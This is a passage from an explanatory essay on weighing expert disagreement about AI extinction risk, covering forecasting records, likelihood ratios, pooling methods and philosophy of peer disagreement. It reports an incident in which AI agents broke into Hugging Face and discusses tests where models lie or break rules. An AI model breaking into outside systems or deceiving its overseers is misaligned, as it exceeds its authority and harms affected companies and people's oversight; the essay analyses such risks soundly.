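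In laboratory tests, researchers give a model a chance to gain by lying or breaking a rule. If they keep changing the set-up until the model misbehaves, both camps would have predicted the result. If the model behaves well, a worried expert may reply that it has only learned to be honest about things the test can check. That could be true, but if both views make a pass equally likely, they also make a failure equally likely, so a failure shouldn't increase anyone's alarm. Such tests become good evidence when researchers fix the design beforehand and the two camps write down different predictions.

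### Agents in real systems

The best-known incident of 2026 happened outside the laboratory, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Hinton saw it as science fiction coming true, while LeCun blamed a badly designed test environment and said the agents had done what people asked.

The figures of 0.9 and 0.6 seem reasonable for the broad event of some developer's agents getting into a real system in 2026. Someone who thinks developers build leaky test environments would expect a leak eventually. So the incident should move a person from 5% to about 7%, which is less than Hinton's remark implies and more than LeCun's.

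Describing the event more narrowly gives a larger likelihood ratio. Suppose the event is that agents attack an outside company without being told to, and that this has a 50% chance if the worried view is right and a 10% chance if the sceptical view is right. The ratio is then 5, and a 5% prior probability for the worried view rises to about 21%. Worried people will prefer the narrow description and sceptics the broad one, and neither camp wrote its description down before July. LeCun in effect rejects the narrow description when he claims that the agents did what people asked. Whether he is right depends on what instructions the agents had and how they interpreted them, which investigators can examine.

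If such incidents are "totally preventable", as LeCun says, then one of the world's leading AI companies failed to prevent one. That slightly supports the premise that people would fail to prevent harm from a far more capable system. But OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development afterwards, as someone who trusts companies to respond to warnings would have predicted.

Further incidents would add up quickly if they were independent. Five of them, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise someone's probability from 5% to about 29%. But companies use similar training methods and test environments, so one fault could cause all five incidents, in which case the later ones would add little evidence to the first.

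Some people had made relevant predictions in advance. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes month by month how AI might advance to superintelligence. By mid-2026, the leading company in the scenario is secure enough to stop criminal hacking groups and disloyal employees. In its latest review, the AI Futures Project doubts that the real companies have reached that level, because Anthropic and OpenAI are not yet secure against current AI agents. *AI 2027 Tracker*, which has followed 53 of the scenario's predictions, reports that most of those about capabilities are running late but calls the ones about safety and security "a different story". The main example is Anthropic's report that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. That ability is dangerous, though defenders can use it too,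 and having it doesn't mean the model has harmful goals.

### How well people have predicted AI progress

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in advance, but an outsider can check whose earlier forecasts about AI were right. The oldest large set of forecasts comes from the 2016 AI Impacts survey. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (Levermore, 2023) compares the survey's median forecasts for narrow tasks with what AI could do by early 2023.

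Levermore used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, only a little better than answering 50% every time, but they had no large bias in either direction. Their score would have been worse if they had predicted each development 1.5 times later (0.26) or 1.5 times sooner (0.29). Levermore admits that his judgements of which tasks AI had mastered were somewhat subjective, and he doubts that accuracy on these questions predicts accuracy on longer-range ones.

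Later forecasts mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, participants made predictions about four tests of AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that AI systems achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
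| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. The likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' view of AI progress is between 2 and 4 on each of the four tests. Multiplying the ratios gives about 65, but that would be right only if the results were independent. Faster general progress than people expected probably explains most of each result, so the true combined ratio is much closer to that of a single test.

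The same participants overestimated progress in green technology, so they weren't simply timid about new technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than formulas that extended the current trend or assumed no change. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such formulas predict well.

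The LEAP panel made a similar mistake in late 2025. Its median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of 15. Earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three, so the advance was smaller than the scores suggest. It still came years before the experts expected it.

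People who expected fast progress made better forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for 2025. Most had found the survey through the website AI Digest. Half of the forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
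|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

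These are good forecasts of test scores, though nobody gave the same questions to a group of sceptics. Among the forecasters, people who expected HLMI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner. The forecasters were less accurate about the world outside the tests. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected three times as much public concern as there was. OpenAI also raised its models' risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance.

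The AI Futures Project assessed its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It concluded that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, while the speed-up that AI gives to AI research fell short of it.

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions concerned computing power, so the graders averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75%. In the later review, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%, but it had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, so AI progress may not have sped up as much as the change suggests. The project was grading its own forecasts and so had a reason to be lenient,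 but it published the figures and admitted that China's government had not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described, and that its largest error concerned how much attention the public would pay to AI.

### Right about capabilities, right about danger?

The tournament results don't support the argument that worried people are probably right about the danger because they have predicted AI progress better. The same people forecast both, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlation between their short-range accuracy and their views on long-range risks was close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

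This finding covers only 38 questions, many of which had nothing to do with AI, so it can't rule out a modest link. But there is also reason not to expect a strong one, because forecasts of test scores bear only on the premises about how capable AI will become, not the ones about harmful goals and failed prevention. Someone who gives each of the five premises a 63% chance puts the danger at 10%. If AI progress convinces her that the first three are certain, her estimate rises to 40%. That is a large change, and a sceptic who is unworried because progress seems slow should take it seriously. But test scores can't raise her estimate above 40%, because the rest depends on premises that nobody has a record of judging well.

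A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also complained that although the AI Futures Project could grade the scenario's claims about test scores and revenue, nobody can grade a claim that a model has safe goals "until something goes properly wrong".

Test scores are also an imperfect guide to capability. More than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus together gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined this as success in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Someone can agree with the 96% and still doubt that such a machine could do a physicist's job or take over the world.

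In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that LEAP's experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Researchers will then be able to check whether people whose forecasts were right over eight years hold different views about extinction from people whose forecasts were right over three.

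### Should governments use the probabilities?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk from AI altogether. They don't object to academics or companies making such forecasts.

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject.
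2. A forecaster can justify a probability by past cases, by a theory, or by a record of good judgement.
3. No past cases resemble extinction by AI closely enough.
4. No theory allows anyone to calculate the risk.
5. Nobody has a record that shows skill at estimating it.
6. Governments therefore shouldn't base policy on such probabilities.

The demand for justification matters most when a policy causes large losses that fall unevenly. If a government bans companies from releasing models that anyone can download and modify, the people who would have used those models lose something because of a risk they may not believe in. But someone who thinks AI may kill her children never agreed to let companies build it, and she could ask them for a justification too. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on whoever wants restrictions, so they examine why risk estimates might be too high but not why they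 might be too low. Their principle is about government and doesn't help anyone estimate how large the risk is.

Narayanan and Kapoor use car insurance to illustrate how past cases can support an estimate. An insurer can look at thousands of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Political events are harder to estimate this way, though Philip Tetlock has argued that even Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015 belonged to a broader class, such as failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps estimate whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

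Defenders of forecasting reply that numerical forecasts have helped with other events that had few precedents. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34%. By 11 February they had raised it to 70%, while some commentators were still writing that it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that forecasting can be useful for rare events, but it is not enough to justify forecasts of extinction, because countries have invaded their neighbours many times and the forecasters had troop movements to watch.

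Astronomers can estimate how often an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe will hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how frequency falls as size grows. No similar theory connects today's AI failures to extinction. One reader added that an asteroid estimate can leave out human action, which gives a clear baseline for deciding how much to spend on protection. This isn't possible for AI, because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable anyway since customers want products that obey. A bare "10%" chance of extinction therefore leaves unclear what governments and companies are assumed to do in the meantime. A forecaster could fix this by giving two numbers, one with a proposed law and one without, which a legislator would need anyway.

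The remaining evidence is judgement. In the tournament, the upper quartile of AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12%, while the lower quartile of superforecasters was close to zero, a difference of at least a hundredfold. Track records are the usual way to decide whom to trust, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that you can't tell from them who overestimates the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One always reports the true probability, and the other does the same except that he never goes below 1%.

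The two differ only on the 1% of events that are less likely than that, and their logarithmic scores on those events differ by around 0.01 on average. Across all events, the honest forecaster's lead is roughly 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Luck moves the score on a single event by about 0.3, so it would take something like 100 million forecasts to detect the lead. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

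The calculation is sound for that mixture of events, but an examiner could detect such exaggeration by asking only about unlikely events. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events expects about ten of them to happen. If the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will, and his mistake will be obvious. The Forecasting Research Institute is working on better methods for low-probability forecasts. The examiner's test would still show only that a person exaggerates the chances of rare events in general, and he might be right about AI.

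Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most errors are overestimates. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and giving a high estimate has become a way to show commitment to AI safety. They also blame the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of 0% if the event happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to report the high end of their range.

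As they note in a footnote, the rule rewards forecasters for reporting the average of the range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The average is about 3.4%, far above the middle value. But 3.4% is the right number for a decision, just as someone about to draw a ball from one of three urns, chosen at random, should average the chances across the urns. So reporting the average is not a bias, although a reader who takes 3.4% as the forecaster's best guess at the true risk will misunderstand the forecast.

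They add that if anyone uses the estimates, superforecasters deserve more trust than AI experts, because domain experts have done worse in past research. The tournament's later results don't support this. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the experts did better on AI progress.

They worry about how probability estimates would be used in cost-benefit calculations. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people equals 80 million expected deaths, which could seem to justify almost any restriction. They want governments to choose policies that help across a range of possible risks and are worth having even if the risk is negligible. A reader asked whether such policies should also be good enough if the risk is high. The same reader pointed out that in the essay they call restrictions on AI development likely to increase existential risk, which is a confident claim about something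 that supposedly nobody can estimate.

The essay makes a strong case that neither Hinton's 10% nor a survey median can justify a law on its own. But if nobody can estimate the risk, there are no grounds for calling it low. Officials still have to decide what to do about AI, and any decision, including waiting, assumes something about how likely disaster is. Stating that assumption as a number at least lets others criticize it.

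### Long arguments and direct data

Some of this dispute would remain even if everyone agreed about the evidence so far. Many machine learning researchers seem to share the distrust of long arguments that the sceptics showed in the 2023 collaboration. They may see no flaw in the case for danger and still give it almost no weight, because in their experience plausible theories usually fail when someone runs the experiment. Such a researcher may answer 5% when surveyed about the probability of extinction without holding a settled belief that matches the number.

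Besides the way probabilities multiply, a good reason to distrust long arguments is that they include only the steps their authors thought of, and reality may contain others that would have stopped the process. Cotra's report shows how far off a careful model can be when one input is wrong.

Those who trust long arguments reply that relying on past experience also involves a theory. "No technology has killed us yet, so this one won't" assumes that superintelligence will resemble earlier technologies in the ways that matter. Trend formulas did beat individual forecasters in the tournament, but they work by extending a series of past values, and no such series exists for the goals of superintelligent machines.

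The two sides also mean different things by caution. In Yudkowsky's example of a toll bridge, a cautious accountant assumes that half as many cars as expected will cross, to avoid overstating the income, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, to keep the bridge from falling. A scientist who refuses to predict extinction without data is cautious like the accountant. This is the right habit for publishing a result, but it can be reckless when someone has to decide whether to build a superintelligence. The engineer's habit has limits too, because a bridge designed for every load anyone can imagine would be too expensive to build.

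Waiting for direct data also assumes that people will recognise it when it comes. Yudkowsky has argued that there will be no fire alarm for advanced AI, only smoke under the door that people can always explain away. The Hugging Face breach fits that description so far, since Hinton and LeCun both know about it and neither has reported changing his mind. A sceptic could avoid this problem by saying now what incident would change his view, in enough detail that he couldn't later blame it on a badly built test environment. A worried expert could likewise say how many years of capable, obedient AI agents it would take for her to give up the premise of harmful goals.

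## How should an outsider weigh experts who disagree?

An outsider who wants an answer now can't wait for Hinton or LeCun to change his mind, and can't check most of what either man claims. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, compares this position to that of a juror choosing between two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but can still ask whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might similarly help a novice choose between two experts: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

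### Goldman's tests

A novice usually can't judge an expert's arguments directly, because they rest on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which only a specialist can check. But he may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. For example, he can see without understanding neural networks that Etzioni never defended his step from "more than 25 years" to "no threat" after Dafoe and Russell attacked it. He learns something about Etzioni's survey from this, but very little about AI. The larger question is harder to judge this way because Hinton and LeCun mostly give separate interviews, so an outsider rarely sees one answer the other. The two camps that debated for eight weeks in 2023 could each state the other's case, so neither plainly ran out of answers. Goldman also warns that a quick, smooth reply may only show that someone is a practised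 debater.

Credentials don't help an outsider choose between Hinton and LeCun. The two shared the Turing Award, and although Hinton has since won a Nobel Prize, both prizes were for work on neural networks. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement, because the people who award it confirm that someone has mastered what they consider the basics of a field, but superintelligence has no agreed basics.

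Knowing what experts stand to gain helps a little in deciding whom to trust. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This kind of evidence is most useful when only one of two experts has something to gain. LeCun's company is building an alternative to today's models, while Hinton no longer works for an AI company, which counts slightly in Hinton's favour. The test is much harder to apply to whole camps, since AI companies, safety groups and the best-known sceptics all have something at stake. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for an outsider to spot, because colleagues with the same bias will confirm one another's claims.

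Goldman suspects that track records are the novice's best evidence. Today only someone who knows astronomy can say whether people in Santa Fe will see an eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there can look up and check. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. An outsider can check forecasts of AI test scores in this way, but not forecasts of extinction. Goldman adds that experts with proven records can vouch for the people they train, but LeCun did postdoctoral research under Hinton, so this doesn't help an outsider choose between them either.

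That leaves the agreement of other experts, which people appeal to whenever they quote a survey or count signatures.

### Counting experts who think alike

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even if he is usually right and they are therefore right just as often.

An expert's agreement with another expert can add no evidence even if he doesn't follow her slavishly. Suppose one expert warns of a danger and a second agrees with her. If he would agree 80% of the time whether or not the danger was real, his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 80 to 80, or 1, and adds nothing to her warning. If he would agree 80% of the time when the danger was real but only 40% of the time when it wasn't, the ratio is 2, and his agreement doubles the odds that the danger is real. His agreement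 could be informative in this way if he reached his conclusion separately, for example through his own experiment, or if he started from her reasons but examined them carefully enough that he might have caught a mistake.

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2011) cites G. A. Cohen's observation that nearly all philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. Kelly argues that a student who holds a view because his teacher holds it gives an outsider no evidence beyond the teacher's opinion. The same applies to colleagues who persuade one another. The 533 Anthropic employees on the copied "Pacing the Frontier" list share an employer and many of the same conversations, so they represent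 far fewer than 533 independent judgements.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much this overlap matters. Suppose *n* experts estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance *v* (the average squared error). If the average correlation between two experts' errors is *r*, the average of all their estimates has an error variance of

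(*v* / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The average of *m* independent experts would have an error variance of *v* / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 1,000 experts and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 1,000 / 200.8, or about 5. Adding more experts hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 / *r*, which is 5 here.

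| Correlation | 10 experts count as | 100 count as | 1,000 count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Correlations of 0.2 are low compared with those in other fields. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites an average of 0.60 among 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* who forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year, as well as correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem, because the formula requires the correlation between experts' errors and these are correlations between their forecasts. Good forecasters' predictions match partly because they are all close to the truth.

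Nobody can measure how much experts' errors about superintelligence overlap, since nobody knows the right answer. But the 2022 tournament gives a hint. Superforecasters and domain experts have very different training, yet both groups gave low probabilities to the results AI later achieved on all four tests of its progress, so some of their errors were probably shared.

An outsider therefore learns more from adding a different kind of expert than from adding another of the same kind. Suppose the 1,000 experts come equally from two professions, with a correlation of 0.2 within each profession and none between them. They then count as about ten independent experts, twice as many as before. Similarly, adding another 1,000 machine learning researchers to AI Impacts' survey would measure such researchers' opinions more precisely, but would hardly make the survey a better guide to the risk. Adding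 a few dozen economists and security specialists who had studied the arguments might make it a much better guide.

### What silence is worth

Signatures and interviews also leave out everyone who says nothing. Suppose 20% of specialists who see a danger speak up, and 10% of those who see none do, perhaps to object to hype. Then 80% of the first group and 90% of the second stay silent, so a specialist's silence has a likelihood ratio of 80 to 90, or 0.89. An outsider who gave her a 50% chance of seeing a danger should lower it to 47%.

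Her silence is even weaker evidence of whether the danger is real, because specialists can be wrong. Suppose a specialist would see a danger 70% of the time if there were one and 40% of the time if there weren't. She would then stay silent 83% of the time if the danger were real and 86% of the time if it weren't. The ratio is about 0.97, so someone who had given the danger a 10% chance should lower it to 9.7%.

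Even the silence of a whole profession is weak evidence. Among 100 such specialists, an outsider should expect about 17 to speak up if the danger is real and about 14 if it isn't, a difference that chance could easily hide. Specialists also stay quiet for shared reasons, such as fear of ridicule or of an employer, so their silences aren't independent. Asking them works much better, although 90% of the researchers AI Impacts asked in 2024 didn't answer.

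### Combining the numbers

The method of combining people's answers can matter as much as the answers themselves. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The average of the two medians is 1.7%.

Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. A probability of 0.38% means odds of about 1 to 262, and 3% means odds of about 1 to 32.3. The square root of 262 × 32.3 is about 92, so the combined odds are about 1 to 92, a probability of 1.1%.

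The methods' results differ more as opinions move further apart. At the end of the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried participants' was 20%.

| Opinions | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% and 3% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 0.12% and 20% | 10% | 1.7% |

The choice of method changes a decision only when the threshold for acting lies between the two results. Suppose a precaution would eliminate the risk, and a government judges that it would cost 1.5% as much as the catastrophe. The government should pay for it if the risk is above 1.5%. With the tournament's figures, it would pay if it used the ordinary average and refuse if it used the geometric mean. If the precaution cost 0.5% or 5%, the method would make no difference. With the collaboration's figures, the method matters for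 any cost between 1.7% and 10%, which covers many policies people might seriously consider.

The ordinary average suits someone who thinks that one group is right and the other wrong, but can't tell which. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks that both groups saw much the same evidence and misjudged its strength in opposite directions. Both methods give too much influence to extreme forecasts. A single forecast of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts are, and a single forecast of 100% in a group of ten makes the ordinary average at least 10%.

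Both calculations give the two groups equal weight, although about 30 AI experts and 80 superforecasters took part in the tournament. If each person counted equally instead, and held their group's median view, the ordinary average would fall from 1.7% to 1.1%, the same as the geometric mean. Someone who wanted a lower number could therefore get it by changing either the formula or the mix of participants.

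### When equals disagree

Any formula of this kind treats opinions like readings from several thermometers. Philosophers disagree about whether people should treat opinions that way. They mostly discuss "peers", who have seen the same evidence and are equally good at judging it.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. Suppose you and a friend are equally good at judging horse races. You think Horse A won and she thinks Horse B did. If you were 70% confident that you were right in each of 100 such disagreements, you would conclude that you had been right in about 70 of them. You would then think yourself the better judge without learning the result of any race. Elga considers this absurd, so he thinks you should be only 50% confident each time.

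Elga answers the worry that people would have to give up nearly all their controversial opinions by arguing that they seldom regard their opponents as peers on such questions. His example is Ann and Beth, two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. Ann already thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion. Similarly, Hinton and LeCun each think the other is wrong about several of the premises, so each has reason to doubt the other's judgement about extinction.

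This reply makes it easy for a group to ignore outsiders, since anyone who rejects its beliefs looks unreliable by the group's standards. Elga answers that people should still listen to opposing arguments, and that his view would make most people defer more than they do. He concedes that his view gives no definite answer when two sides disagree so deeply that they share no basis for judging each other. The disagreement about superintelligence may be that deep for the most committed people, but not for an outsider who has no views on the connected questions.

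Hinton appears to have moved a long way towards his critics. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a web page that accompanies their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, write that Hinton's independent assessment of the chance that AI kills everyone is above 50%. Hinton has explained that the 10% to 20% he usually quotes takes account of people who worry less. Under the equal weight view, he should make roughly this adjustment. But an outsider who then averages Hinton's public figure with LeCun's counts the less worried opinion twice.

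Kelly thinks the equal weight view neglects the evidence itself. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but two peers misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. When they meet, both move to the average, 80%. On the equal weight view, their new belief is reasonable, even though both misread the evidence and neither has looked at it again.

Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, is that people should consider both the original evidence and their peers' judgments of it. A mathematician with a correct proof should become less confident if one colleague after another independently calls it unsound, but the proof still counts for something. As more independent peers give their opinions, those opinions should count for more relative to the original evidence. With enough peers, Kelly and Elga would give the same advice.

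They also agree about the complete novice. Kelly accepts that someone who knows only what several equally reliable people believe should give each opinion equal weight. The two views differ about a reader who can follow some of the argument. If she finds a real mistake in the case for danger, Kelly would let her lower her estimate below what the experts' opinions alone would support. She has to be careful because, as he admits, bad reasoning can feel exactly like good reasoning.

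There is little direct evidence about superintelligence, which on Kelly's view should make expert opinion relatively more important. But experts influence one another heavily, which makes their opinions less informative. The balance between these two effects depends on how independent the opinions are, and nobody has measured that.

The equal weight view also has a problem when applied to itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that not everyone believes the view, so anyone who does should become less sure of it. If Elga were 90% confident in the view and met a peer who was 10% confident, he would have to drop to 50% to follow it. This is a good reason for an outsider not to treat the view as a settled rule, though it doesn't prove the view false.

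### Three policies

An outsider who wants a simpler approach could defer to the wider profession, defer to those who have engaged with the arguments, or judge the arguments directly.

An advantage of deferring to machine learning researchers as a whole is that nobody chose them for their views on AI risk. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The best objection to adopting that estimate is that these researchers are experts on only some of the premises behind it, so it is partly a guess.

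Deferring to those who have engaged avoids that problem, but Trammell's filter tends to leave a group more worried than the people who started. An outsider could reduce this bias by counting anyone who can state and answer the main arguments, whatever they conclude. Thorstad would then qualify, and so would the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration, who typically spent 80 hours on it. But deferring to this group would no longer give a clear answer, because people who have engaged hold estimates as far apart as 0.12% and 20%.

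Yudkowsky and Soares recommend the third policy, advising readers to assess the arguments on both sides, including their own, for themselves. They treat the lack of consensus as a sign of an immature technical field, and argue that immaturity usually makes a technology safer. Physicists who still disagreed about the basic properties of matter, for example, were nowhere near building a nuclear weapon. But AI developers grow their systems through training without understanding how they work inside. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to physicists who could somehow grow larger and larger bombs without knowing why they exploded. If two thirds of the most decorated physicists warned that the bombs might kill distant civilians, and the other third called this ridiculous, the disagreement would not be reassuring.

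Yudkowsky and Soares are right that disagreement doesn't show that AI is safe, and they accept that it doesn't prove their case. Disagreement gives some support to the premise that people would fail to prevent harm, because engineers who can't agree on how a machine will behave are less likely to keep it under control. But experts in an immature field would probably also disagree if the technology were going to be harmless, so their disagreement can't be strong evidence of danger. Immaturity should also reduce confidence in detailed predictions of disaster, including theirs. Their "two thirds" is Hinton and Bengio, with LeCun as the remaining third, which is a very small sample of people who worked closely together.

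The best objection to judging directly is that outsiders are bad at it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) calls the approach "extremely unpromising", because training gives experts a significant advantage over everyone else. A patient who has read two papers about a drug is poorly placed to overrule a pharmacologist. The objection is weaker here than in medicine, since nobody has trained on superintelligence and parts of the argument need no technical knowledge. Anyone can see that an argument with five premises, each 80% likely, doesn't make its conclusion 80% likely. But whether training can reliably give a machine safe goals is a technical question, and an outsider who reads one persuasive book about it may adopt the book's conclusion while believing that he has judged for himself.

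An outsider would do better to use a different policy for each part of the question. She can check the logic herself, and rely on people with good forecasting records about how capable AI will become. For harmful goals and failed prevention, she can use the range of opinion among people who have engaged with the arguments, including sceptics. If she gives the three premises about capability a combined chance of 90%, and informed people give each of the other two anywhere from 5% to 60%, the chance that all five premises are true is between 0.2% and 32%. That range is wide, but a single number would hide how much of the uncertainty comes from the two premises that experts know least about.

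### Exaggerated disagreement

People with something to gain can also make experts look more divided than they are. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, discussed this danger in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). Tobacco companies had spread doubt about the harm from smoking to delay regulation, and fossil fuel interests had done the same with global warming. Baum thought most scepticism about superintelligence was honest at the time, but he expected AI companies to have a strong motive to play down the risk. He thought a campaign to spread doubt would probably work, because the subject is so uncertain and there are already plenty of sceptics to quote.

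A company could do this without corrupting anyone, by paying to publicise sincere sceptics and leaving worried experts to find their own audience. An outsider should give less weight to how often she hears an opinion, but she shouldn't hold the publicity against the expert who holds that opinion. The same caution applies to warnings that safety organisations publicise.

The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because the tobacco companies disputed an established finding, that smoking causes cancer. Nobody has established a comparable finding about superintelligence, so a lobbyist who says that experts disagree about it is telling the truth. He misleads people if he implies that experts disagree about every step of the argument, or that the risk must be small because they disagree. A legislator can test this by asking him which premise is in dispute and who disputes it.

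The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, tries to answer that kind of question for governments. Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations supported it. It makes no policy recommendations. It describes what researchers know and where they disagree, without averaging their opinions into a single probability. For example, the report says that current systems lack the abilities that a loss of control would require, and that experts differ widely on how likely one is later.

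Describing the disagreement suits a dispute in which a pooled figure depends so much on the formula and on who takes part. A worried chairman and a sceptical contributor can both sign an accurate description of their disagreement, even if neither accepts the other's estimate. But a minister who reads that opinions differ widely doesn't learn how many experts hold each view, or how independently they reached it. The description can also go out of date quickly. The 2026 edition came out five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it couldn't record whether the breach changed any contributors' minds.
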